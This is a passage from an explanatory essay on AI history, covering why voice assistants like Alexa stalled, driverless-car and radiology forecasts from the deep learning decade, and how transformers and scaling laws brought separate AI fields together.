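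The kit did let skills share some components. Amazon supplied ready-made slots for common items such as dates, so a better date recogniser could improve every skill that used dates. Amazon could also replace the underlying neural networks without asking developers to change anything, because the interface between the networks and the skills consisted only of intents and slots. This was good engineering, but it limited what a better network could achieve. However well the network understood a sentence, it still had to reduce it to one of the intents on the list. In 2017 Amazon was already using neural networks to recognise speech and trying them out for choosing intents, so the limit was not a lack of neural networks.

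Most skills apparently attracted little interest. *Examining User Reviews of Conversational Systems* (Atefi, Truelove and colleagues, 2020) collected 100,252 customer reviews of 2,817 skills and found that about 87 per cent of the skills had fewer than 50 reviews, compared with half of mobile apps in an earlier study. Having few reviews is only weak evidence of having few users, because people who talk to a speaker have to go to a website to write a review. But the reviews were also spread very unevenly. Skills for streaming audio and for controlling lights and other home devices received 46 per cent of them, while all the astrology skills together had 134 reviews. The complaints classified in the study were often about the content of skills. One customer who had expected a skill to answer questions wrote, "Nope. It just tells you random facts".

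### Speech recognition improved much more

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the words that the machine replaced with others (substitutions, *S*), the words it left out (deletions, *D*) and the words it added (insertions, *I*). Then they divide by the number of words in the correct transcript, *N*:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

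If a person says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the machine writes "set timer for tin minutes please", it has left out "a", replaced "ten" with "tin" and added "please". Dividing these three errors by the six words spoken gives a word error rate of 50 per cent.

Word error rate gives every wrong word the same weight. If a user says "set a timer for ten minutes", the transcripts "set the timer for ten minutes" and "set a timer for two minutes" each contain one wrong word out of six, so both score 17 per cent, but only the second would set the timer for the wrong length of time.

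In 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognition was as good as a human's. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports tests on recorded telephone calls from a standard test set. In one half of the set, called Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in the other, CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. For a human comparison, the researchers added the recordings to the work Microsoft sent each week to a commercial transcription firm, without mentioning that they were special. One transcriber wrote down each recording and a second corrected the result.

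IBM's researchers thought that the firm's error rate was suspiciously high. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, ran their own comparison with three transcribers chosen for the quality of their past work. These transcribers took 12 to 14 hours over each hour of audio and listened to it three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked their transcripts. The word error rates below include Microsoft's figures as it revised them in February 2017:

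| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system (Xiong and colleagues) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcription firm (Xiong and colleagues) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system (Saon and colleagues) | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber (Saon and colleagues) | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400. Its system had no lead over IBM's best transcriber, and on CallHome it made over 60 per cent more errors than that transcriber. IBM's researchers called human parity on CallHome a "distant dream". They also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, so the systems had already learned from recordings of those voices. The systems had less training on calls like those in CallHome, which made up only 15 of the nearly 2,000 hours of speech that IBM used.

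People transcribe speech more accurately when they take more care. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites an earlier study in which very careful transcribers made errors on 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of words and quick ones on 9.6 per cent. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) raises the question of where researchers should "draw the line on human effort", and notes that even careful listeners often find conversation ambiguous. Microsoft had therefore matched professionals doing a normal day's work on telephone calls, but not the best that people can do. Telephone calls are also easier to transcribe than speech from across a noisy kitchen.

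Still, deep learning had removed more than half of the errors in just a few years. The best earlier systems had got 14 per cent of Switchboard words wrong, according to Saon and colleagues. None of the new systems was built around a transformer, but both companies used a version of ResNet, a network that other researchers had designed for recognising images. This was an early case of the sharing between fields that Raskin credits to the transformer.

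Better speech recognition could improve the assistants only up to a point, because they could still handle only the kinds of requests their makers had planned for. Suppose the software transcribes 80 per cent of requests correctly and the makers have defined an intent for 70 per cent of them. If the two are independent, 56 per cent of requests succeed. Perfect speech recognition would raise this only to 70 per cent. The other 30 per cent would still fail, including most of the requests for which somebody might want an intelligent assistant rather than simple voice control.

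### What people used the assistants for

The Conversation's *If Google Assistant or Siri aren’t smart enough for you* cites a survey in which most iPhone and Android owners had tried their phone's voice assistant, but 70 per cent of iPhone owners and 62 per cent of Android owners never or very rarely used it. Those who did mostly used it at home or in the car, where strangers couldn't hear them and their hands were often full.

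Speakers had no screen, so their owners used them for a few things that worked. Firstpost's *AI Race* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes former managers at Google and Amazon. The former Google manager said that most people gave the company's assistant only a few easy jobs, including timers and music. The former Amazon manager said that customers enjoyed asking about the weather and setting alarms, but that few ordered anything. These are former employees' recollections, and the companies' own usage figures would be better evidence. Carpenter, a journalist, described similar habits in *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (2022), writing that his family used their Echo only for music, timers and news of parcels.

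Shopping mattered most to Amazon, but Carpenter cites a 2020 survey in which 2 per cent of respondents said they regularly shopped by voice and 63 per cent had no interest in doing so. Amazon has said that more than half of Echo owners have used the device to shop. This doesn't contradict the survey, because Amazon's figure includes people who have done so only once. The company declined to say how often its customers shopped this way or how much they bought.

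### Amazon's losses and the end of the first assistants

Amazon sold Echo speakers at or below cost and hoped to earn the money back later, as Gillette does by selling cheap razors and expensive blades. Dave Limp, who ran the devices business, said in 2019 that Amazon made money when people used a device, not when they bought it. But customers paid nothing to use an Echo for tasks such as setting an alarm.

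The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents showing that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, including more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019. A former senior employee told the newspaper, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer" (reprinted in Kanebridge News, *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*).

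Headlines often attribute the whole loss to Alexa. One example is Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars*, although the article itself explains that the figure also covers Kindle e-readers and other devices. Alexa's loss could be smaller than the total, since the devices business also spent more than $1 billion developing a home robot and lost money on a video-calling gadget. It could also be larger, because profits from the Kindle and the Ring doorbell offset some of the losses elsewhere. Outsiders can't work out Alexa's actual loss from what the newspaper published.

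Amazon's accounting made the losses easier to tolerate. Teams could claim credit for an estimate of what customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying a device, which the company called "downstream impact". This is reasonable for a Kindle, whose owner will probably buy e-books. The Echo had no equivalent of e-books, so its team claimed part of the revenue from music subscriptions, shopping and Prime memberships. Former executives told the newspaper that if a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both teams could claim part of the same membership fee. Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, often asked managers to show him how they would make a profit without counting downstream impact.

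Several companies then made cuts. Amazon announced 18,000 lay-offs, and the division working on Alexa was a major target. In January 2023, Google's parent company laid off 12,000 people, including 16 per cent of the engineers who worked on operating systems for its home devices. Microsoft had shut down Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and retired the Windows app in 2023. Cortana had started on Windows Phone, which Microsoft later gave up, so its decline was partly a result of that platform's failure. In March 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Financial Times that voice assistants were "dumb as a rock". He was promoting newer AI at the time, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

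### Why the assistants got stuck

Former employees blame the way their companies ran the projects. John Burkey, an engineer whom Apple assigned to improve Siri in 2014, said that its vocabulary was stored in one enormous database, "one big snowball" of names and places in nearly two dozen languages. To add a few phrases, engineers had to rebuild the whole database, which took up to six weeks. A more complex feature, such as a new search tool, could take almost a year. Burkey saw no way for such a system to become something like OpenAI's ChatGPT.

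This explains why Siri improved slowly, but Alexa also stalled, even though Amazon had avoided the problem. Its engineers built Alexa's skills as separate pieces that could change independently, and they required the software to learn a new skill in minutes. As a result, outside developers wrote thousands of skills, but Alexa's owners still mostly asked for music, weather and alarms.

The business explanation also fits Amazon and Google better than Apple. A former Amazon executive said managers spent too much on gadgets that worked with Alexa, such as microwaves, and too little on helping people find and set up skills. Google spent years copying Alexa, a former manager there said, and put advertisements into its home products without earning much from them. Apple, though, never needed Siri to earn money directly. Firstpost reports that the company successfully used Siri to sell iPhones. If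 a lack of revenue had held assistants back, Siri should have pulled ahead of the others, but it did not.

Worries about privacy probably had some effect. An assistant has to read people's email to remind them of their flights, and it needs a microphone that is always on to respond at any moment. Carpenter notes that customers grew wary after reports that Amazon recorded and stored audio from Echo owners' homes. But he mentions this as an obstacle to selling more advertisements through Alexa, and privacy worries can't explain why an assistant failed to understand a question about rice and fish. Hundreds of millions of people also accepted the microphones.

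All four companies' assistants relied on a finite list of commands with a voice interface. This shared technology is the best single explanation, though the other factors affected how long each company took to respond. The voice made the problem worse. A phone shows an icon for every app, but a speaker gives no sign of which requests will work, and its human-sounding voice encourages people to ask for things it can't do. After a few failures, it makes sense for users to stick to setting timers.

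Some specialists identified the technical problem while the assistants were still popular. In the 1980s, Boris Katz of MIT built a program that answered questions in ordinary English, and the later assistants drew on his ideas. In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), he said he was proud to see them in everybody's pocket but almost embarrassed, because "these programs are so incredibly stupid". To show what the programs lacked, he used the sentence "This book would not fit in the red box because it is too small." A person knows that "it" means the box. If "big" replaces "small", "it" means the book, though the grammar is the same.

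Katz was equally doubtful about the language models that OpenAI had begun to publish. He said that predicting the next word was "just counting words and numbers", and that machines would need something like a baby's experience of the physical world. Language models have since learned, largely from text, to handle sentences like the one about the box. Katz may still be right that this isn't real understanding, but he judged the assistants he had helped to inspire better than he judged what would replace them. Even an expert who had been disappointed by one technology for years could not forecast the next, which lends some support to Harris's view of the Siri clip.

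### In defence of the timer

Measured by the number of homes they reached, voice assistants were far more successful than expert systems or Lisp machines, and few inventions from an AI laboratory had ever spread so widely. Atefi and colleagues put the number of Alexa devices in use at over 100 million in January 2019, and Kanebridge News later reported more than 500 million worldwide. Amazon said in 2023 that customers' use of Alexa had risen by 30 per cent in a year.

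Of the skill reviews that Atefi and colleagues collected, 77 per cent gave three stars or more out of five, but ratings varied greatly with the task. Only about 5 per cent of reviews of streaming skills gave one or two stars, compared with 54 per cent for skills that controlled lights, locks and other equipment in the home. A streaming skill has to start the right sound, while a smart-home command may have to travel from the speaker to Amazon, then to the lamp maker's server and then to the lamp, and it can fail at every stage. Customers who review skills aren't typical of all customers, but the gap is so large that the type of task must have mattered.

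A cook with wet hands who wants to set a ten-minute timer has little need for general intelligence. An intent-and-slot system suits this task because the developer can guarantee that a given sentence will always trigger the same command. Language models lack that guarantee, which became a practical problem when Apple and Amazon rebuilt their assistants as Siri AI and Alexa+.

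## Driverless cars and radiologists: two forecasts from the deep learning decade

The first voice assistants used neural networks to recognise speech, but people still wrote the list of commands. In driverless cars and in radiology, the reading of medical scans, deep learning was supposed to do the central task itself. In 2019, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* named autonomous vehicles among the products deep learning had made possible. Engineers no longer had to write rules for what a pedestrian or a tumour looks like. If hand-written rules caused the earlier disappointments, forecasts about these two fields should have been more accurate.

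### What the carmakers promised

Unlike the companies that sold voice assistants, the carmakers gave dates:

| Who and when | Promise | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Software that helped with steering and braking while the driver watched the road |
| Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals, working in a ride service in 2021 | Test cars with a safety driver |
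| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | Test cars with a safety driver |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A trial version of new driving software for a small group of owners, who had to be ready to take over |

Ford and Volkswagen closed the company that was developing Ford's system in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, came closest to what they had promised. In October 2020 it opened a driverless ride service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix. The service grew slowly at first, and Waymo did not report on its first million miles without a human driver until February 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

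### Why nearly every mile is not enough

Many times a second, a driverless car's sensors record its surroundings, neural networks pick out the people, vehicles and signs, and software predicts where everything will move and plans a path. The networks work best in scenes that resemble their training data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the psychologist Gary Marcus describes a Tesla that encountered a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person, partly hidden by the sign, nor the sign, which wasn't in its usual place, and the driver had to take over. Each scene like this is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car on the road all day will keep encountering them.

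Suppose a car handles 99.99 per cent of its miles without a mistake that a driver would need to correct. It still fails once in 10,000 miles:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 failures per million miles

Suppose also that one failure in ten would injure somebody if there were no driver to take over. The car would then have 10 injury crashes per million miles, almost three times the 3.77 that Waymo reports for human drivers in the places where it operates. To match those drivers, the car could fail only about 38 times per million miles, which is a success rate of 99.996 per cent. A company that improves its car from 90 per cent to 99.99 per cent has eliminated 999 of every 1,000 failures but still can't remove the driver.

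The same arithmetic explains why demonstrations impressed people. On a 20-mile trip, this car has a 99.8 per cent chance of making no mistake, and a passenger could expect one failure in about 500 such trips. A voice assistant that failed once in 500 requests would work very well, because the user could just repeat the request.

Showing that a car is safe also takes a very long time. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of driving *m* million miles without one is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rm* is about 3. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a company needs about 14 million miles without such a crash (3 ÷ 0.21) before it can be fairly confident that its car does better. Waymo's cars had driven just over 7 million miles when the company published a comparison with human drivers in December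 2023 (Waymo, 2023). That was enough to find fewer injury crashes overall, but not to tell whether there were fewer serious ones.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has driven far more since then. In September 2026 it began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California, where companies must file their ride counts with the state regulator, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month. That is about 51,000 a day, 50 per cent more than in September 2025 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

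By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human rate. Its figures imply about three serious-injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, though they rest on crash reports that it must file with the federal government and that outsiders can check. It also raised the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's. A more serious limitation is that the comparison leaves out freeways and covers only the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas, so it is poor evidence about driving in snow.

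Waymo's cars also still need people, so "driverless" slightly overstates their independence. In the third quarter of 2026, they stopped for help from remote staff 161,824 times in California, about 1,760 times a day or once every 206 miles. If each of these stops counted as a failure, the cars would have 4,900 failures per million miles, far more than the imaginary car above. But they had only 6.0 collisions per million miles, and the regulator counts any contact, however slight. Stopping for remote help when a car gets stuck turns a possible crash into a delay. Ford and General Motors had the same option, so remote help can't be the whole reason Waymo succeeded.

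The business is less settled than the safety record. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their California miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Waymo had also stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

It is hard to tell how much of Waymo's progress came from the transformer. Its researchers have used the design in at least two models. MotionLM, published in 2023, treats small movements of cars and pedestrians as tokens and predicts the next one, as a language model does with text. A year later they built EMMA on Google's language model Gemini. EMMA planned the car's path directly from camera images, but it could take in only a few frames at a time and couldn't use lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo's cars rely on to measure distance. Both models came after the Phoenix service opened. The crash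 figures cover the whole system, including sensors, maps and remote staff, so they don't show how much any one part contributed. Transformers have probably helped Waymo expand, but there is little evidence that they made the driverless taxi possible.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, made the most famous forecast of the deep learning decade at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. He said that people should "stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes his next words, which most retellings omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." His deadline was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest.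 The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on the stage objected and that he too found the argument compelling.

At first the forecast seemed ahead of schedule. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes many later models that beat radiologists on test sets, and counts over 700 radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

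Most of these models detect one kind of finding in one kind of image, such as a broken rib in a chest scan. To cover an ordinary day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them and know which to use. About 60 per cent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up only a minority of scans. This resembles Alexa's 25,000 skills, although deep learning had replaced hand-written rules with examples. Engineers still had to collect a new set of examples for each finding, and a pneumonia detector could not detect broken ribs.

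Models also did worse outside the hospitals where they were trained. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, whose equipment and record-keeping differ. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time where it was trained might then be right only 70 per cent of the time elsewhere, making three times as many errors. Many developers would not have noticed the drop, because 38 per cent of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. Test sets also tend to leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses, so they contain too many of the cases that doctors find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make.

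Software that scores well in tests and works as intended may still not help patients. This happened in American clinics with an older, simpler kind of program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Early trials went well, and by 2010 doctors were using such programs on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and discovered no more cancer. In a separate experiment, doctors without the software found 68 per cent of the cancers, while doctors using it found barely half. Many of those using it had apparently assumed that an unmarked image showed no cancer.

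General-purpose models can at least accept any image, but they have been less impressive on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and five leading AI models on 50 images, each with one clear but hard diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. Qualified radiologists scored 83 per cent, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases and ran the tests in August 2025, on models that their makers have since replaced, so the gap may well be smaller now. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found considerable improvement on mammograms but judged GPT-5 "not quite ready for independent clinical use".

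Specialised models are becoming broader too. Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model that drafts a whole report from a patient's images, earlier scans and medical history. Such a model would remove the need to choose among dozens of detectors, but it would still have to be shown to work at hospitals its makers had never seen.

### What happened to the profession

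The number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade in which Hinton expected them to become unnecessary. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. In 2025, average pay rose 9 per cent to $571,000, and American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that Britain has 32 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to a report by Harrison.ai, which sells a remedy for the shortage.

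About half of radiologists in the United States had adopted AI in some form by 2024. Doctors interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* use it to decide which scans to look at first, sharpen images and help summarise reports. AI has had little effect on radiologists' employment, partly because reading images is only one of their tasks. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

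Suppose a department does 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent reading images. If AI halves the reading time, the work falls to 82 hours. If patient numbers then rise by 25 per cent, and all the work rises in proportion, the department needs 102.5 hours and has to hire. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew by that much between 2018 and early 2025. Some of this growth came from an ageing population, and some from scans becoming quicker and cheaper, which leads doctors to order more of them.

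The result depends heavily on the assumption that radiologists spend 36 per cent of their time reading images. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. If a radiologist reads images for 90 per cent of the day, the same calculation gives about 69 hours, so nearly a third of the work would disappear. Data from hospital radiologists in 2012 may therefore make the job look safer than it is.

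Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. The American public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. Hospitals would save money if Katz were right, but they can't test this on a large scale while the rules stand. High employment is therefore weaker evidence about what AI can do than it first appears. But the rules don't explain why models lost accuracy at new hospitals.

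### Late or wrong

Hinton has revised his forecast several times. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a podcast interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called himself "way early" and gave two reasons. He hadn't realised that cheaper scans would lead to more scans, and his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job where he only read images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

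Some failed forecasts can fairly be called early. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted arrived thirty years late. Forecasts in the 2010s that taxis would soon drive themselves were wrong by a few years in some American cities and are still wrong nearly everywhere else. The cars needed to become more reliable, and further work made them so. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was wrong about the scale as well as the date. Ford and General Motors failed because they gave up before their cars were ready, and their investors did not benefit from Waymo's later success.

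Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, and he advised against training more radiologists. Gans separates the two. The prediction concerned Hinton's own field and may turn out to have been early rather than wrong. The advice depended on how hospitals work, what patients need and who pays, which he knew much less about. Even if AI reads every scan by 2040, the advice was wrong, because an American trainee who ignored it in 2016 would have qualified five or six years later, during a shortage of radiologists. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

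A forecaster whose prediction fails can keep saying that it was only early. After winning the Nobel Prize in 2024, Hinton told a trade fair in Berlin that AI would be able to replace radiologists "in about five years", though he added that they would be doing other things (heise online's *Geoffrey Hinton*). His first five years had already run out. Waymo can answer doubts about driverless cars with its crash count over millions of miles. Comparable evidence for radiology would have to show software reading ordinary, unselected scans at unfamiliar hospitals, with no doctor checking, and missing no more than radiologists do. IDx-DR, one of the few programs that the FDA allows to work without a doctor, checks adults with diabetes for a single eye disease and must refer the patient to a specialist if the photograph is too poor.

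## How the separate fields of AI came to share one kind of model

AI systems can use the same method without learning anything from each other, like the separate radiology models for pneumonia and broken ribs. Harris and Raskin said this kind of separation began to end in 2017, when AI's fields "started to become one". The fields do share far more than they used to, but experiments have only partly established how much progress in one field improves the others.

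### Four fields before 2017

In the 2000s, a researcher who wanted a computer to recognise bicycles in photographs usually began by writing a program to measure features such as the direction of the edges in each part of the picture. A fairly simple statistical program then learned which measurements indicated a bicycle. Speech researchers estimated how likely each sound was to produce a given stretch of recording and, as in Jelinek's work at IBM, how likely one word was to follow another. Translation software counted how often phrases matched in documents people had already translated, then pieced together the most probable sentence. In robotics, engineers mostly wrote equations for how an arm moves when its motors turn, and software used them to plan the arm's path to an object such as a cup.

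Raskin was therefore right that the fields had different textbooks, but he made them sound too isolated. Jelinek's team had already applied its statistical methods for speech to translation in the late 1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews, archives and computational analysis, reports that the American government also pushed AI towards benchmarks at about that time. A benchmark is a task with a shared set of examples and a score, usually for accuracy. Benchmarks attracted researchers who preferred statistics to hand-written rules, and gave people working on speech and on vision the same idea of what counted as progress.

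Deep learning began to bring the fields closer together five years before the transformer. In 2012 a neural network won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and vision researchers soon stopped choosing by hand what to measure in a picture, because networks could learn this from examples. Speech recognition moved to deep networks around the same time, and Google's translation service followed in 2016.

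Each field still favoured its own design. Vision researchers used convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights across a picture to detect the same pattern anywhere in it. Translation and much of speech recognition used recurrent networks, which process one item at a time and carry forward a running summary. But researchers also borrowed designs from other fields, as when Microsoft and IBM used a vision network to transcribe telephone calls.

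Google researchers designed the transformer for translation in 2017, and it took several years to reach the other fields. By 2020 OpenAI was using it for images, video and mathematics, and in 2022 Google used it in the robot model RT-1. This timeline fits Karpathy's dates for the merger better than Raskin's. The fields already measured progress and trained models in the same way, and the transformer gave them a common design.

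### How one transformer handles text, pictures and sound

The following steps use figures from two recent experiments. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Apple on text and images. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) also covers sound.

1. Software cuts the data into tokens. A sentence such as "Fruit flies like a banana" becomes a handful of words or word fragments. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 square patches, in 16 rows of 16. Ten seconds of sound become 400 codes, each standing for a fortieth of a second and chosen from a list of about 4,000.
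2. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and all the lists have the same length. For a word fragment or a sound code, the software looks up the list in a table, which it adjusts during training. A patch already consists of numbers, 588 of them (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), so the software multiplies them by a grid of weights to get a list of the right length.
3. The transformer updates each list by mixing in information from the others, and repeats this in every layer.
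4. From the final lists, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

The mixing in step 3 is simple arithmetic. When the network processes "flies" in the banana sentence, it calculates a score for each token so far, which measures how relevant that token is to "flies". Suppose "Fruit" scores 2 and "flies" itself scores 0. To turn scores into weights, the network uses the formula

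weight of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

where e is about 2.718. Here e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so "Fruit" gets a weight of 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, and "flies" gets 0.12. The new list for "flies" is then 88 per cent information from "Fruit" and 12 per cent from "flies". In "Time flies like an arrow", the information comes from "Time" instead. The word "flies" ends up with a different list of numbers in each sentence, and later layers can treat it as a noun in one and a verb in the other.

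This calculation doesn't depend on what the numbers stand for. A patch showing part of an ear can take information from a patch showing whiskers in the same way, so the same code works for text, pictures and sound. Older designs were more specialised. Convolutional networks were built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and recurrent networks on the assumption that data arrive in order. A transformer has weaker assumptions built in and has to learn such regularities from examples, which is one reason it needs so many.

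### The same kind of curve in every field

Researchers measure how well such a model predicts by its loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability of *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. This is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the average loss falls as the model, the data or the computation grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used this one:

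*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)^α

*N* is the number of parameters, and *L*∞ is a floor that no model could get below, because some of the data is unpredictable. *N*₀ and α are constants that the researchers fit to their results. For small pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, they found a floor of 2.20, an *N*₀ of 63 and an α of 0.13. A model with a million parameters should therefore have a loss of

2.20 + (63 / 1,000,000)^0.13 = 2.20 + 0.28 = 2.48

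The part of the loss above the floor, which a better model could still remove, falls to 0.21 with ten million parameters and to 0.16 with a hundred million. Each tenfold increase in size removes 26 per cent of it. Progress is therefore predictable, but each further step requires a model ten times as large as the last.

Henighan and colleagues worked at OpenAI and found curves of this kind for images, video and mathematics problems, and they compared them with earlier results for language. Their image, video and mathematics models were almost identical, though the language models were wider and had fewer layers for their size. The percentages below follow from their fitted constants:

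| | Loss above the floor removed by a tenfold larger model | Growth of the best model size when computation grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 15% | 5.4 times |
| Images (32 × 32 pixels) | 26% | 4.5 times |
| Mathematics | 31% | 4.9 times |
| Video | 42% | 5.1 times |

The right-hand column is strikingly uniform, and Henighan and colleagues called the exponents behind it "nearly universal". The rates of improvement in the other column differ much more. (Language looks slowest partly because the researchers could not estimate its floor, so its figure refers to the whole loss.)

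Other groups extended these results. *NaViL* (2025) traces scaling laws from language to translation, then to vision transformers with up to two billion parameters, and then to models trained on several kinds of data at once. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models of this last kind, using a version of the formula with a separate term for the number of training tokens, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

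Here *E* is the floor, and *A* and *B* are further fitted constants. The exponent α was 0.308 for text and 0.311 for pictures with captions, and β was 0.338 and 0.339, so the two kinds of data gave almost the same curve. But with ten times the computation, the best model size grew only about 3.4 times, less than the 2020 figures. Khandelwal and colleagues found growth of about 3.2 times for text and images and 4.2 times for audio. The general shape of the curves has held up since 2020, but the supposedly universal exponent has turned out to depend on how researchers run the experiment.

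These curves are good evidence that one design works for many kinds of data, but they don't show that the fields help each other. Most of the models from 2020 were trained on only one kind of data, and an image model can follow the same formula as a language model without learning anything from that model.

### Methods, money and skills

The talk does not distinguish between three ways that merging the fields could speed up AI. Researchers can copy each other's methods, fields can benefit from the same chips and investment, and a single model can apply what it learned from one kind of data to another.

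The best-supported part of Raskin's claim is that fields can copy each other's methods. Many language models now use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Builders of models for text, images and sound have adopted it too. But not everything that works for language works as well elsewhere. Language researchers had found that a model can train on the same text up to four times with little loss of benefit. Khandelwal and colleagues tested repetition on images and found that a second pass was worth 63 per cent of the same amount of new data, and a third pass only 23 per cent. For audio, a third pass was worth 43 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the type of network they used, but anyone who had copied the rule for text would have wasted computing time. Karpathy's "most improvements" is therefore more accurate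 than Raskin's "any advance".

Shared hardware can lead separate fields to the same kind of model even if their researchers never read each other's papers, because a faster chip helps both vision and speech. Engineers developed graphics chips to draw computer games, and these chips turned out to suit neural networks. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay published by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, suggests that other AI techniques might have become dominant if the chips had not appeared. Koch and Peterson also credit the rise of deep learning to large datasets and better computing rather than to any major intellectual advance.

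The remaining possibility is transfer inside one model. If this transfer were large, it would be the most powerful of the possibilities, because each new kind of data would improve everything the model does. Researchers can measure it by training models with and without the extra data.

### When one model learns from text, images and sound

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) defines two kinds of data as competing if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models, each trained on only one kind and the same amount of it. If the joint model does better, the data are in synergy. The paper used a formula to predict how large a model and how much data were needed to move from competition to synergy. A model trained on speech and text then reached synergy, as predicted.

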